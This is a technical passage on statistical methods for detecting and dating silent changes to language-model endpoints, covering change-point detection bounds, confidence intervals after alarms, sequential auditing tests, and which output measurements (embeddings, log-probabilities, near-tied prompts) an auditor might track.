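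### Detectable changes that are hard to date

Liu and colleagues work out how strong a change must be for a test to find it, without asking when it happened. They measure its strength by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 z(n-z)/(n\sigma^2)$, the squared jump multiplied by an effective sample size. The minimax rate for detection is

$$\sqrt{p\log\log(8n)} \quad\text{if } k \ge \sqrt{p\log\log(8n)},$$

$$\max\Bigl\{k\log\frac{e\,p\log\log(8n)}{k^2},\ \log\log(8n)\Bigr\} \quad\text{if } k \text{ is smaller}.$$

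A suitable test reliably finds changes whose strength is a large enough multiple of this rate, but no test can reliably find changes at a small enough multiple. The formula changes at the value of $k$ where their test drops its threshold, which is about 42 coordinates in the running example. Above that point the rate no longer depends on $k$, because the plain sum of squared CUSUMs is as good as any other statistic, and its noise depends only on the number of coordinates summed.

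The table shows the jump size that the detection rate and the dating condition each require in the running example, with all unknown constants set to one.

| Coordinates that move | Jump needed for detection | Jump needed for the dating condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| 768 | 0.28 | 3.5 |

The true constants may differ between the two columns, so only the trend within each column means much. Going from 10 coordinates to 768 barely affects detection but makes the dating condition almost nine times as demanding. A test could easily detect an update that slightly changed every coordinate of the embedding, even if inspect could not find a usable direction.

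A test can detect a change without dating it precisely. The test in Liu and colleagues compares the first $t$ readings with the last $t$, only for $t = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, which makes eleven comparisons for the running example's 2,160 readings. This is enough because a comparison at roughly the right $t$ still contains much of the signal. Estimating the date means choosing between neighbouring readings, and that requires information about what the jump looks like.

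With only one coordinate, there is no direction to find, and the change size needed for dating is nearly the same as the size needed for detection. Verzelen and colleagues show that a single change becomes detectable when its noise-free CUSUM peak exceeds about $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ noise levels, or 2.0 for a record of this length. Just above that threshold, the best possible dating error already depends only on the jump and the noise, not on where the change falls.

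The best possible dating error is less clear when there are many coordinates and the change is just above the detection threshold. *Optimal multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional data* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2020) left the exact rate open. The steep rise in the table's last column may therefore be partly due to limitations of inspect or of the proof, rather than to the problem itself.

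### Checking the guarantee on the running example

For the running example, the left-hand side of the dating condition without $C$ is

$$\frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.5}\sqrt{\frac{10 \times 8.68}{2160}} \approx 0.80.$$

If all 768 coordinates moved with the same total jump, the figure would be about 7. The first figure is encouraging only if $C$ is small, but the proof in Wang and Samworth requires $C$ to be at least 288. With that value, the jump would have to be about 115 times the noise level, which would be obvious in a plot. If the jump stayed at 0.5, the record would instead have to contain more than 13,000 years of hourly readings.

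The other numbers are no better. The last step of the proof implies a $C'$ of about 10,000, which makes the error bound about 85,000 hours for a record of 2,160. The theorem also puts the probability that the bound holds at no less than

$$1 - \frac{4}{\sqrt{p\log(n/2)}} - \frac{9}{\log(n/2)}.$$

With 768 coordinates, this is negative until the record has more than about 25,000 readings, nearly three years' worth, and it reaches 90% only after more than $10^{45}$ readings. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for any record an auditor will ever have, but it does show how the error scales.

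The bound on the direction is just as loose. Wang and Samworth prove that the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is very likely at most

$$\frac{32\lambda\sqrt{k}}{\tau\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the soft threshold. With its theoretical value of 5.9, this comes to about 51 in the running example. A sine can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. But it can also be evaluated for their simulation with 500 readings, 1,000 coordinates and a jump size of 2, where it comes to 58. The average angle there was 34 degrees, a sine of 0.56, with the smaller threshold that they recommend in practice. The bound was too large by a factor of about a hundred.

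Simulated dating errors are more useful, though most are for a jump size of 0.8. To make the running example comparable, the auditor could average the hourly readings over blocks of 2.56 hours. The noise level would then fall by a factor of 1.6, the jump would become 0.8 noise levels, and the record would have about 840 blocks. The closest simulated records have 1,000 readings, and multiplying their errors by 2.56 converts them to hours.

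| Simulated record (1,000 readings) | Error in readings | Equivalent in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Direction known | 8.1 | 21 |
| 3 of 1,000 coordinates move | 9.5 | 24 |
| 32 of 1,000 coordinates move | 20.7 | 53 |
| All of 500 coordinates move | 36.8 | 94 |
| All of 1,000 coordinates move | 57.7 | 148 |

With ten coordinates moving, the running example falls between the second and third rows, so a typical error of one to two days seems realistic. The error could be somewhat larger, because the simulated jumps vary in size across coordinates, which makes them easier to find than ten equal jumps. If all 768 coordinates moved, the error would be more like four to six days, which is a real but gradual loss of accuracy. The condition is sufficient for accurate dating, but a record that doesn't meet it can still give a rough date.

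### Several changes in one record

Guarantees get much weaker when the record may contain more than one change. For inspect with random intervals, Wang and Samworth prove an error bound proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2\log(np)}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\tau^4},$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is now the smallest jump in the record and $\tau$ the shortest stretch between changes, as a share of the record. (The ends of the record count as changes here.) Two changes that divide the record into thirds make $1/\tau^4$ equal to 81. If some stretch lasts only a week of the 90 days, it is about 27,000. The smallest jump and the shortest stretch also set the bound for every change, so one minor update can spoil the guarantee for a major one.

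Pilliat and colleagues show that this is far from the best possible. Let $r$ be the number of readings from a change to the nearest other change or end of the record. Their method finds every change for which

$$r\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \ge c\,\sigma^2\left[k\log\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{p\log(n/r)}}{k}\right)+\log\frac{n}{r}\right],$$

with $c$ a constant, and very probably reports no false ones. Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$, $k$ and $r$ all belong to the change in question. No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. With $c$ set to one, changes like the one in the running example would have to be about three and a half days apart.

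This condition is stricter than the one for a single change, where $\log\log(2n/r)$ can replace $\log(n/r)$. If there is only one change, its date determines how many readings fall on each side. If there may be more, the method has to search every date and every interval length at once, which gives noise more chances to look like a change.

The guarantee on the date is also coarser. The error is less than half the smallest $r$ that would satisfy the condition, or about 40 hours in the running example with the constant set to one. This bound is well above the four-hour scale of $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ because the interval that reveals the change limits how closely this method can date it.

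For one coordinate, *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) shows that if the jump times the square root of the spacing is below about $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$, no method can make the dating error shrink relative to the length of the record as the record grows. Above that level, the lower bound on the error is again of order $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$.

Kim, Lee and Lin (2024), in *Bayesian optimal change point detection in high-dimensions*, look only at the coordinate that moves most and require changes to be at least one window apart. The method's dating error is close to the best possible rate, but with 30-day windows at least one coordinate has to move by more than 0.65 times its noise level, which is four times the movement in the running example.

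*High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (Maeng, Wang and Fryzlewicz, 2026) presents a bottom-up method that starts with very short segments and repeatedly merges the neighbours that differ least, judged by both the sum and the maximum of the CUSUMs. Its condition applies to each change's own jump and spacing, and the error in each date depends on that change's jump, so a small update elsewhere does less harm. Early merges rely on few readings and can misplace a boundary, so a later step moves the boundaries.

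### How often to query

All of these errors are numbers of readings, and the auditor decides how much time a reading covers. Suppose each hourly reading is the average of $m$ independent responses, and a single response has noise level $\sigma_1$. The hourly noise level is then $\sigma_1/\sqrt{m}$, and the scale of the dating error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{m\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\ \text{hours}.$$

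The dating error is $\sigma_1^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ responses, which depends only on the size of the change and the noise in a single response. Dividing this by the query rate of $m$ responses an hour gives the error in hours.

If each hourly reading in the running example is the average of 25 responses, $\sigma_1$ is 5 and the scale is 100 responses. The last column of the table shows how far apart two candidate dates must be for an analyst who knows the jump to choose correctly between them 95% of the time.

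| Responses per hour | Jump, in hourly noise levels | Error scale | Distance for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 4 hours | 43 hours |
| 100 | 1 | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| 400 | 2 | 15 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 3 minutes | 32 minutes |

Querying four times as often also halves the left-hand side of the dating condition, from 0.8 to 0.4. Monitoring for four times as long would have nearly the same effect if the change were still in the middle of the record. But the error scale would remain four hours, and a year-long record is more likely to contain a second change. An auditor with a fixed number of queries and a good idea of when the change happened does better to concentrate them around that time.

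Averaging within the hour loses almost no precision in the first two rows, because the uncertainty there spans many hours. In the last row it loses information, because hourly averages can show which hour contains the change but not when in that hour it happened. Once the hour is clear, adding more responses to each average does not make the date more precise. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* adds that if no coordinate can move by more than a fixed amount, the date can be recovered exactly only when the number of coordinates is much larger than $\log n$. With fewer coordinates, the total jump cannot become large enough.

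To date a change to within less than an hour, the auditor has to store each response with its timestamp and subtract the usual average for its prompt, since different prompts get different answers. The auditor also has to spread the queries through the hour, because collecting 2,000 responses in the first minute of every hour would leave 59 minutes in which the model could change unobserved.

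## How is a margin of error put on the date?

The simulated errors above suggest that the date in the running example would be off by a day or two. An auditor publishing a date needs a margin calculated from the record itself, such as an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true change point. Statisticians usually derive such an interval from a limit distribution, which is the distribution that the suitably scaled error approaches as the record grows.

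### Why an extra logarithm rules out an interval

The natural scaling divides the error by $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which is four hours in the running example. If the scaled error has roughly the same distribution however long the record gets, one table of quantiles works for every record. Wang and Samworth's bound does not guarantee this, because it allows the scaled error to grow like $\log\log n$, so the scaled error need not have a limit distribution. Dividing by $\log\log n$ as well does not help. If the bound is loose and the error stays within a few multiples of $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, the result shrinks to zero, and an interval based on it would have no width.

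Kaul, Fotopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Inference on the change point in high dimensional time series models*, therefore look for an estimator whose error has no extra logarithm. They prove that for any small probability $a$, the error is at most $36\sigma^2/(a\lVert\delta\rVert^2)$ readings with probability of about $1-a$. With $a$ at 5%, this bound is 2,880 hours in the running example, which is longer than the whole record and so no use as a margin of error. But the bound establishes the scale of the error, which makes a much sharper calculation possible.

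### Least squares with plugged-in means

If the average readings before and after the change were known, the best date would be the split that minimizes the total squared distance between the readings and the averages for their side. The plug-in estimator uses estimated averages instead. It starts from a rough guess at the date, averages the readings on each side, and soft-thresholds both lists of averages to remove noise. It holds these lists fixed while it searches for the best split, then repeats the whole process once from the new date.

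In the earlier example with four coordinates and eight readings, the change comes after the fifth reading. We subtract each coordinate's average over the record and start by guessing that the change comes after the fourth reading. The first four readings then average (−1.25, 1.25, −0.63, 0.25), and the last four average the same values with opposite signs. Soft-thresholding at 0.75 leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) before the guessed date and (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) after it. The table shows each reading's squared distance from the first of these lists minus its squared distance from the second.

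| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −6.5 | −2.5 | −6.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

Readings 1 to 5 are closer to the old averages and readings 6 to 8 are closer to the new ones, so the estimate moves from 4 to 5. It stays at 5 in the second round.

Two rounds are enough in theory as well. The first brings the error down to the right scale times a factor that depends on the number of coordinates, and the second removes that factor. Kaul and colleagues simulated 425 readings of 750 coordinates, with a jump of 2.1 noise levels a fifth of the way into the record. The root mean squared error was 3.3 readings after the first round and 2.0 after the second, compared with 5.5 for inspect. The method needs a reasonably long record. With 200 readings and 500 coordinates, its error was 11.5, about twice that of inspect.

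### The error as the peak of a random walk

Suppose the averages are known exactly, and consider a split that comes $s$ readings too late. It compares $s$ new readings with the old averages. Relative to the true split, the quality of the fit changes by

$$-s\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\sum_{t=z+1}^{z+s}\delta\cdot W_t.$$

As $s$ increases, this is a random walk that falls by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ per step on average, with a standard deviation of $2\sigma\lVert\delta\rVert$ per step. Splits that come too early produce a second, independent walk in the other direction. The estimated date is where the two walks reach their highest point, and the error is the distance from that point to the start.

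In the running example, the walk falls by 0.25 an hour on average, but each hourly step has a standard deviation of 1. Four hours from the true date, it has fallen by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so it may easily be above its starting point. The average fall equals the standard deviation only after 16 hours, which is why the interval has to be much wider than the four-hour error scale.

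When the jump is small, the peak may be many steps away. A sum of many independent steps is close to normal whatever the distribution of the noise, and the walk approaches Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Kaul and colleagues prove that if the jump shrinks towards zero as the record grows,

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}(\hat z - z)\ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max_{s}\,\{2B(s)-|s|\},$$

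where $B$ is a Brownian motion running in both directions from zero. The right-hand side is the location of the peak. This is the same limit as for a single coordinate, so the number of coordinates no longer matters once the estimated averages are good enough.

Yao derived the distribution function of this peak in 1987. For $x > 0$, the probability that it lies at or below $x$ is

$$1+\sqrt{\frac{x}{2\pi}}\,e^{-x/8}-\frac{x+5}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt x}{2}\right)+\frac32\,e^{x}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{3\sqrt x}{2}\right).$$

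At $x = 11.03$ this equals 0.975. Since the distribution is symmetric, 95% of scaled errors are between −11.03 and 11.03.

| Share of errors covered | Half-width, in units of $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ | Half-width in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 6 hours |
| 90% | 7.7 | 31 hours |
| 95% | 11.0 | 44 hours |
| 99% | 19.8 | 79 hours |

Half of all estimates would be within six hours of the truth, but the 95% interval is more than seven times as wide as that range. For a normal distribution, it would be less than three times as wide. An auditor who doubled the standard error would get a slightly wrong margin of 10.2 units, since the standard deviation of the peak is $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.1 units. This standard deviation is also why the simulated error with a known direction was about five times $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$.

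The other case is a jump that stays the same size as the record grows. Only a few readings then separate plausible dates, so the steps don't average out and the limit remains a random walk. The walk's distribution depends on the noise distribution, which the analyst has to supply. Kaul and colleagues find the quantiles by simulating 3,000 such walks. With normal noise and a jump of 4.5 noise levels, as with 2,000 responses an hour, the peak is at exactly the right reading in about 98% of records, compared with 9% in the running example.

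The Brownian formula's accuracy depends on how many readings the uncertainty covers. An auditor can't classify a real record's jump as "shrinking" or "fixed", because the record has only one jump of one size. When the uncertainty covers dozens of readings, as in the running example, the formula approximates the walk well. Even at a jump of 2.1 noise levels, the two calculations gave nearly the same interval in simulations, about ±3.9 and ±3.8 readings in a typical case.

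Some silent changes may apply only at certain hours, for instance if a provider serves a cheaper version at busy times. *High Dimensional Change Point Models for Two-Directional Data* (Kaul, Baral and colleagues, 2026) derives limit distributions for readings arranged on two time axes. The intended use is climate data, with years on one axis and days on the other, but the auditor's record would also fit, with 90 days on one axis and 24 hours on the other. Suppose the change in the running example affected only twelve consecutive hours of each day. Averaging each day into one reading would halve the jump and raise the error scale from 4 hours to 16. Using both axes would raise it only to 8, because the method measures the jump in each part of the day before it averages.

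### Does the running example meet the conditions?

The limit distributions hold only if the plugged-in averages are very accurate. This condition depends on a sparsity number $s$, which Kaul and colleagues define as the number of non-zero entries in the old or new list of averages, whichever has more. It differs from $k$, which counts the coordinates that change.

Almost every coordinate of a raw embedding has a non-zero average, so $s$ would be 768 even if only one coordinate moved. Subtracting each coordinate's average over the whole record makes $s$ equal to $k$. In the running example, an affected coordinate then averages about −0.08 before the change and 0.08 after it (or the reverse), while the others average zero apart from noise. An auditor could subtract the average of an earlier baseline period instead, but a one-week baseline would shift every coordinate by a random error of about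 0.08, half the movement the method has to find.

For the shrinking-jump limit with normal noise, the main condition is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\cdot\frac{s\log\max(p,n)}{\sqrt{n\tau}}\ \to\ 0.$$

With constants set to one, soft-thresholding can estimate the averages in the running example to within about 0.27, but the theorem needs them to within about 0.06. The ratio of these errors is 4.7, when it should be close to zero. Without centring, the ratio would be about 360. Noise with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, such as Laplace noise, raises the power of the logarithm to 3/2 and the ratio to 13. If the change stayed in the middle of the record, it would take about 12 years of hourly readings to bring the ratio for normal noise down to 1.

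A weaker result only requires estimates of the averages that are accurate to within a small fraction of the jump. An error of 0.27 against a jump of 0.5 is much closer to meeting this requirement. But the weaker result only guarantees a dating error of the order of $s\log\max(p,n)$ times the usual scale, which is about 300 hours here, and it provides no limit distribution.

The constants are unknown, so a ratio of 4.7 does not prove that the interval fails. Simulations give a better idea of how much the ratio matters. Kaul and colleagues simulated records of 275 to 425 readings, with 50 to 750 coordinates and the change a fifth of the way in, and built nominal 95% intervals for them. The ratio in these settings is about 1.5 to 2.1. With normal noise, the Brownian intervals contained the true date in 88% to 95% of records. Coverage was lowest for the shortest records with the most coordinates,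 where the ratio was highest.

Those intervals were also too narrow. The Brownian formula gives a half-width of about 4.3 readings in these simulations when it uses the true jump and noise, but the estimated half-widths averaged 3.2 to 4.0. This is probably because noise inflates the estimated jump. The jump enters the formula squared, so a 10% overestimate shortens the interval by 17%. The running example would probably do worse, because its ratio is more than twice as high as in any of these simulations.

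The limit distribution implies a root mean squared error of 20 hours for the running example, but comparable simulations of inspect gave 24 to 53 hours. If the errors keep the same general shape, the interval should widen in proportion, from 44 hours on each side to roughly two to five days.

Correlation between coordinates also affects the margin of error. The formula uses the noise along the jump direction, which has variance $\delta^{\top}\Sigma\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a reading. In these simulations, neighbouring coordinates had a correlation of 0.5, which raised this variance from 1 to 1.8. The same increase would widen the ideal interval in the running example from ±44 hours to ±79. Correlation between successive readings widens the interval further.

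### Intervals for several changes

For records with more than one change, Liu and Liu derive a limit distribution for every date that U-PRA refines. The error again has the scale $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, and the limit is again the location of the peak of a Brownian motion with downward drift, but the windows that protect each date from the other changes add noise. When the candidate date moves forward by one reading, a new reading enters the right-hand window, an old one leaves the left-hand window, and the reading in between crosses from right to left. The crossing reading counts twice, which quadruples its variance, so the variances add up to $1 + 4 + 1 = 6$, compared with 4 for least squares. The interval is therefore one and a half times as wide, or ±66 hours in the running example.

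The theorem assumes independent readings, jumps below a fixed limit and changes at least two windows apart. The result also requires the jumps to shrink, although the theorem does not list this as an assumption. An error is a whole number of readings, so for a fixed jump the scaled error can take only evenly spaced values and can't approach a continuous distribution. The spacing is 0.25 units for a jump of 0.5, which is negligible in an interval 33 units wide, but more than six units for a jump of 2.5.

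The window length multiplied by the square of the largest coordinate's jump must also be much greater than $\log(np)$. In the running example with 30-day windows, the product is 18 and $\log(np)$ is 14. In simulations with normal noise and a jump of about 2.5, the intervals that compare averages covered the true date in 93% to 97% of cases. Liu and Liu counted an estimate only if its distance from the true date was no more than a quarter of the length of the shortest estimated segment, so these percentages exclude the worst errors.

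Such intervals describe uncertainty about when a change happened, not whether it happened. When Liu and Liu applied U-PRA to DNA copy-number data from bladder tumours, comparing averages gave 29 change points and comparing ranks gave 51. Only 19 were common to both, judged by whether their intervals overlapped. Several of the change points found by only one of the comparisons also had narrow intervals.

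Each 95% interval also has its own 5% chance of missing the true date. Liu and Liu show that the errors in different dates become independent as the record gets longer, so three intervals are all correct about 86% of the time, and ten about 60%. To be 95% sure of three dates at once, each interval has to cover 98.3% of errors. For the least-squares limit, this raises the half-width from 11.0 to 16.8 units, or from 44 to 67 hours in the running example.

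*Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series* (Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a method that doesn't start from an estimated date. The method searches every coordinate for changes, at every position and over many lengths of time, using a single threshold for the whole search. If the readings in a stretch differ too much for constant averages to explain, that stretch must contain a change, and it serves as the interval. In long records, the chance that any interval is wrong stays below the chosen level. The method also allows different coordinates to change at different times.

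This protection makes the intervals wider. If the whole jump of 0.5 fell on one coordinate, a CUSUM would need about 400 hours centred on the change to reach a threshold of 5, so the interval would be about 17 days long, compared with less than four days for the least-squares interval. The method also tests each coordinate separately, so in the running example, where no single coordinate stands out, it would usually report nothing. That leaves the auditor without a date, but it is safer than reporting a precise date with no guarantee.

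### Dating a change after a live alarm

A live monitor ends the record just when the readings look unusual, so none of these intervals can be trusted after an alarm.

If a false alarm stops the monitor before the model has changed, every possible estimate of the date is too early. Suppose false alarms come every 90 days on average and the provider changes the model on day 90. For the common CUSUM monitor, which restarts its running total whenever the evidence for a change disappears, the waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential, so the chance of one before the change is about 63%.

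True alarms also distort the estimate. Noise that happens to resemble the change triggers the alarm sooner, so the jump tends to look larger than it is in the shortest records. The estimated date cannot be later than the alarm, but it can be much too early. If the old and new distributions are known and the monitor waits for a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the effect on the date is small, because the chance that later readings would reverse the evidence is at most one in 1,000. The effect is larger with a lower threshold.

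The greater difficulty in high dimensions is that few readings come after the change. In the running example, even a monitor given the jump direction in advance would take about 50 hours to raise an alarm. If the auditor estimated the new averages from those 50 readings, the ratio in the condition for the limit distribution would rise from 4.7 to about 20. Waiting for more readings eases this problem and shows whether the alarm was real, but it cannot remove the selection effect, because the readings that locate the change are mostly the ones that set off the alarm.

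Saha and Ramdas construct confidence sets for the date that allow for the stopping rule. They first prove that the usual guarantee is impossible for any monitor that is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because the change might come after the alarm, and no set of dates up to the alarm could then contain it. They therefore limit the guarantee to cases where the alarm comes after the change. Among those cases, the set contains the true date at least 95% of the time, or whatever share the user chooses.

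Their method tests every candidate date up to the alarm. If the true change came earlier than the candidate, the readings just before the candidate will look new. If it came later, the readings just after the candidate will look old. The method calculates a likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence, over stretches of every length, and takes the largest. The candidate stays in the set if this number is below

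$$\frac{2}{\alpha\,r_t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $r_t$ is the estimated probability that the monitor would have reached time $t$ without a false alarm. The auditor finds $r_t$ by running the monitor on simulated data without a change. The factor is needed because the guarantee counts only records that got as far as the change, so an error in those records carries more weight.

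With $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is 40 when false alarms are very unlikely and 80 when half of all unchanged records would already have ended in a false alarm. In the running example, if the direction is known, the log-likelihood ratio against a wrong date grows on average by 0.125 for each hour between that date and the true one. A wrong date must therefore be about 30 hours from the true one to be ruled out at a threshold of 40, and about 35 hours at a threshold of 80. The sets still grow when a monitor has run for several times its average interval between false alarms, because $r_t$ falls quickly.

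The size of the set also depends on how much the analyst knows. In the simulations below, the average of one coordinate rose from 0 to 1 at reading 500, with a noise level of 1. The target was 92.5% in the second row and 90% in the others.

| What the analyst knows | True alarms where the set contains the date | Dates in the set | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both averages | 94% | 12 | 13 readings |
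| The old average, and that the new one is at least 0.75 | 97% | 16 | 14 readings |
| Only that the old one is at most 0.25 and the new one at least 0.75 | 98% | 24 | 24 readings |

If these sizes grow in proportion to $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, they correspond to about 50, 65 and 95 hours in the running example. But the simulations have only one coordinate, so the comparison assumes the auditor already knows the jump direction.

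The method works with any monitor, including one whose inner workings are unknown, as long as the auditor can run it on simulated data. Simulating an unchanged endpoint is the hard part. The basic version requires knowing the distribution of the readings before the change, which an outsider can only estimate from old readings. The extension to unknown distributions requires identifying the possible distribution under which the monitor raises false alarms soonest. Such a distribution exists for some standard families, but finding one for 768 correlated embedding coordinates would be much harder.

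A monitor can make the later dating easier by reporting which coordinates moved. The live version of Bastian and colleagues' method compares a clean training period with recent blocks of every length and lists the coordinates that cross its threshold. In long records, the probability of listing any unchanged coordinate stays below a chosen level. The auditor can then weight only the listed coordinates, although the alarm has also influenced this choice.

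### An audit that shows whether, not when

Some sequential tests detect a change without estimating its date. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a regulator who has certified one version of a model and wants to check that a provider still serves it. The test sends a stream of prompts to the certified version and the current one, and another program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

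The test then works like a series of bets. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the two versions will differ on the next prompt. It starts with one unit of wealth, and each result multiplies that wealth. If the versions behave alike, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

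A tolerance setting $\varepsilon$ divides the wealth by $e^{\varepsilon}$ after each prompt, so that small differences don't count. If successful bets increase the wealth by 2% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 150 prompts with no tolerance, or about 300 with a tolerance of 0.01.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

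The time when the wealth reaches 20 does not estimate when the model changed. The test assumes two fixed versions, so if they differ from the start, that time depends only on how quickly evidence accumulates. If the provider switches versions during the audit, it also depends on earlier bets. If the wealth had fallen to 0.1 before the switch, the same 2% growth per prompt would take about 270 prompts to reach 20 instead of 150.

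An auditor who keeps the scores and their timestamps can still look for the date afterwards. Because the test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the impossibility result in Saha and Ramdas does not apply, and a confidence set can have the ordinary, unconditional guarantee. However, a monitor with this permanent cap on false alarms cannot have a limit on detection delay that holds for every possible change date, so a change late in a long audit may take much longer to detect.

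## Which measurements of a model's output should be tracked, and do real updates move only a few of them?

The running example assumes that the auditor records text embeddings and that an update moves ten of their 768 coordinates. The auditor could record several other measurements instead, some of which respond to much smaller changes. The scale of the dating error is $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, so a measurement whose jump is twice as large relative to its noise gives a date four times as precise for the same change.

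### Log-probabilities of the first token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token from them. Some endpoints return the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens along with the text. These log-probabilities vary a little between identical requests, but far less than the sampled text does.

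Chauvin and colleagues send an endpoint the letter "x" and ask for a single token of output. They collect ten responses from each of two periods, average each token's log-probability within each period, and calculate

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|\bar a_i^{\text{after}}-\bar a_i^{\text{before}}\bigr|,$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens that appear in any of the lists. If the averages for three tokens go from −0.20, −2.10 and −3.00 to −0.25, −1.80 and −3.10, the differences are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, and $S$ is 0.15. When a token is missing from one response's list, they give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. To judge whether $S$ is surprisingly large, they pool the responses, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

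To find out how small a change this test can detect, they built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five open models, or 290 in all. The models have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, added random noise to the weights of others, and deleted between a thousandth and all of the weights in the rest. The fine-tuning data were ordinary conversations with GPT-4, chosen to keep the changes subtle.

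They compared log-probabilities with accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra and with model equality testing, which compares the text of longer answers. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is higher when comparing an original model with an altered one than when comparing two sets of responses from the same model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

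| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of a year of hourly sampling, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 146 |

The intervals for log-probabilities and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in sensitivity is uncertain, but log-probabilities clearly cost less. The prices assume one response to each prompt every hour, at GPT-4.1's rates, so collecting ten responses to a prompt takes ten hours. For the price of the algebra questions, an auditor could collect more than 2,000 log-probability responses an hour. If the errors in those responses were independent, the time scale of the dating error would shrink by the same factor.

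The gap was also wide when the change was to delete weights. Log-probabilities reached an AUC of 0.9 with about a thousandth of the weights deleted, while the algebra questions needed a sixteenth deleted and model equality testing needed half. The choice of prompt hardly mattered. The longest of 16 prompts had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the single-letter prompt.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) was the hardest change for every method to detect. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. After one step, LoRA had moved the smallest model's weights a distance of $4.3\times10^{-9}$, compared with $1.3\times10^{-5}$ for ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the smaller distance to the rank of the correction, which was at most eight. They treat the LoRA update as an approximation to the full update that is smaller because it keeps only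 the eight largest components.

However, the rank limit can't explain a 3,000-fold gap. The best rank-eight approximation of an 896-by-896 matrix (896 is the width of that model) keeps at least $\sqrt{8/896}$, or 9%, of its length. The gap more likely arises because a LoRA correction normally starts at exactly zero and the benchmark used a very low learning rate. After 256 steps, the gap had narrowed to 250-fold. A provider that trains a LoRA update long enough to change the model's behaviour would probably produce a much more visible shift.

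The main limitation is access. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 23% returned log-probabilities. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, of several closed models tested, gave usable log-probabilities. Access can also end while a model is being tracked. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing one-token requests for its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

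### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

In later work, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) for endpoints that return only text. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts whose two most likely first output tokens have almost equal logits.

Suppose one token's logit exceeds the other's by $g$. At temperature $T$, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, the model chooses the leading token with probability

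$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

Suppose also that an update widens the gap by 0.05 and the temperature is 0.01. If the tokens were tied before the update, the leading token's share of the answers rises from 50% to 99.3%. If the gap was already 1, that share was already practically 100% and stays there.

A change of $\varepsilon$ in the gap shifts the probability by about $\varepsilon P(1-P)/T$, while a single answer has standard deviation $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $\varepsilon^2P(1-P)/T^2$. As the temperature falls, this ratio grows without limit for a tied prompt, because $P(1-P)$ stays at one quarter, but falls to zero for any other prompt, because $P(1-P)$ shrinks faster than $T^2$. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a whole vocabulary.

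Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small variations between runs make near-ties common. To find them, the method sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. In tests on nine open models, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts got more than one answer. Among 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one such prompt.

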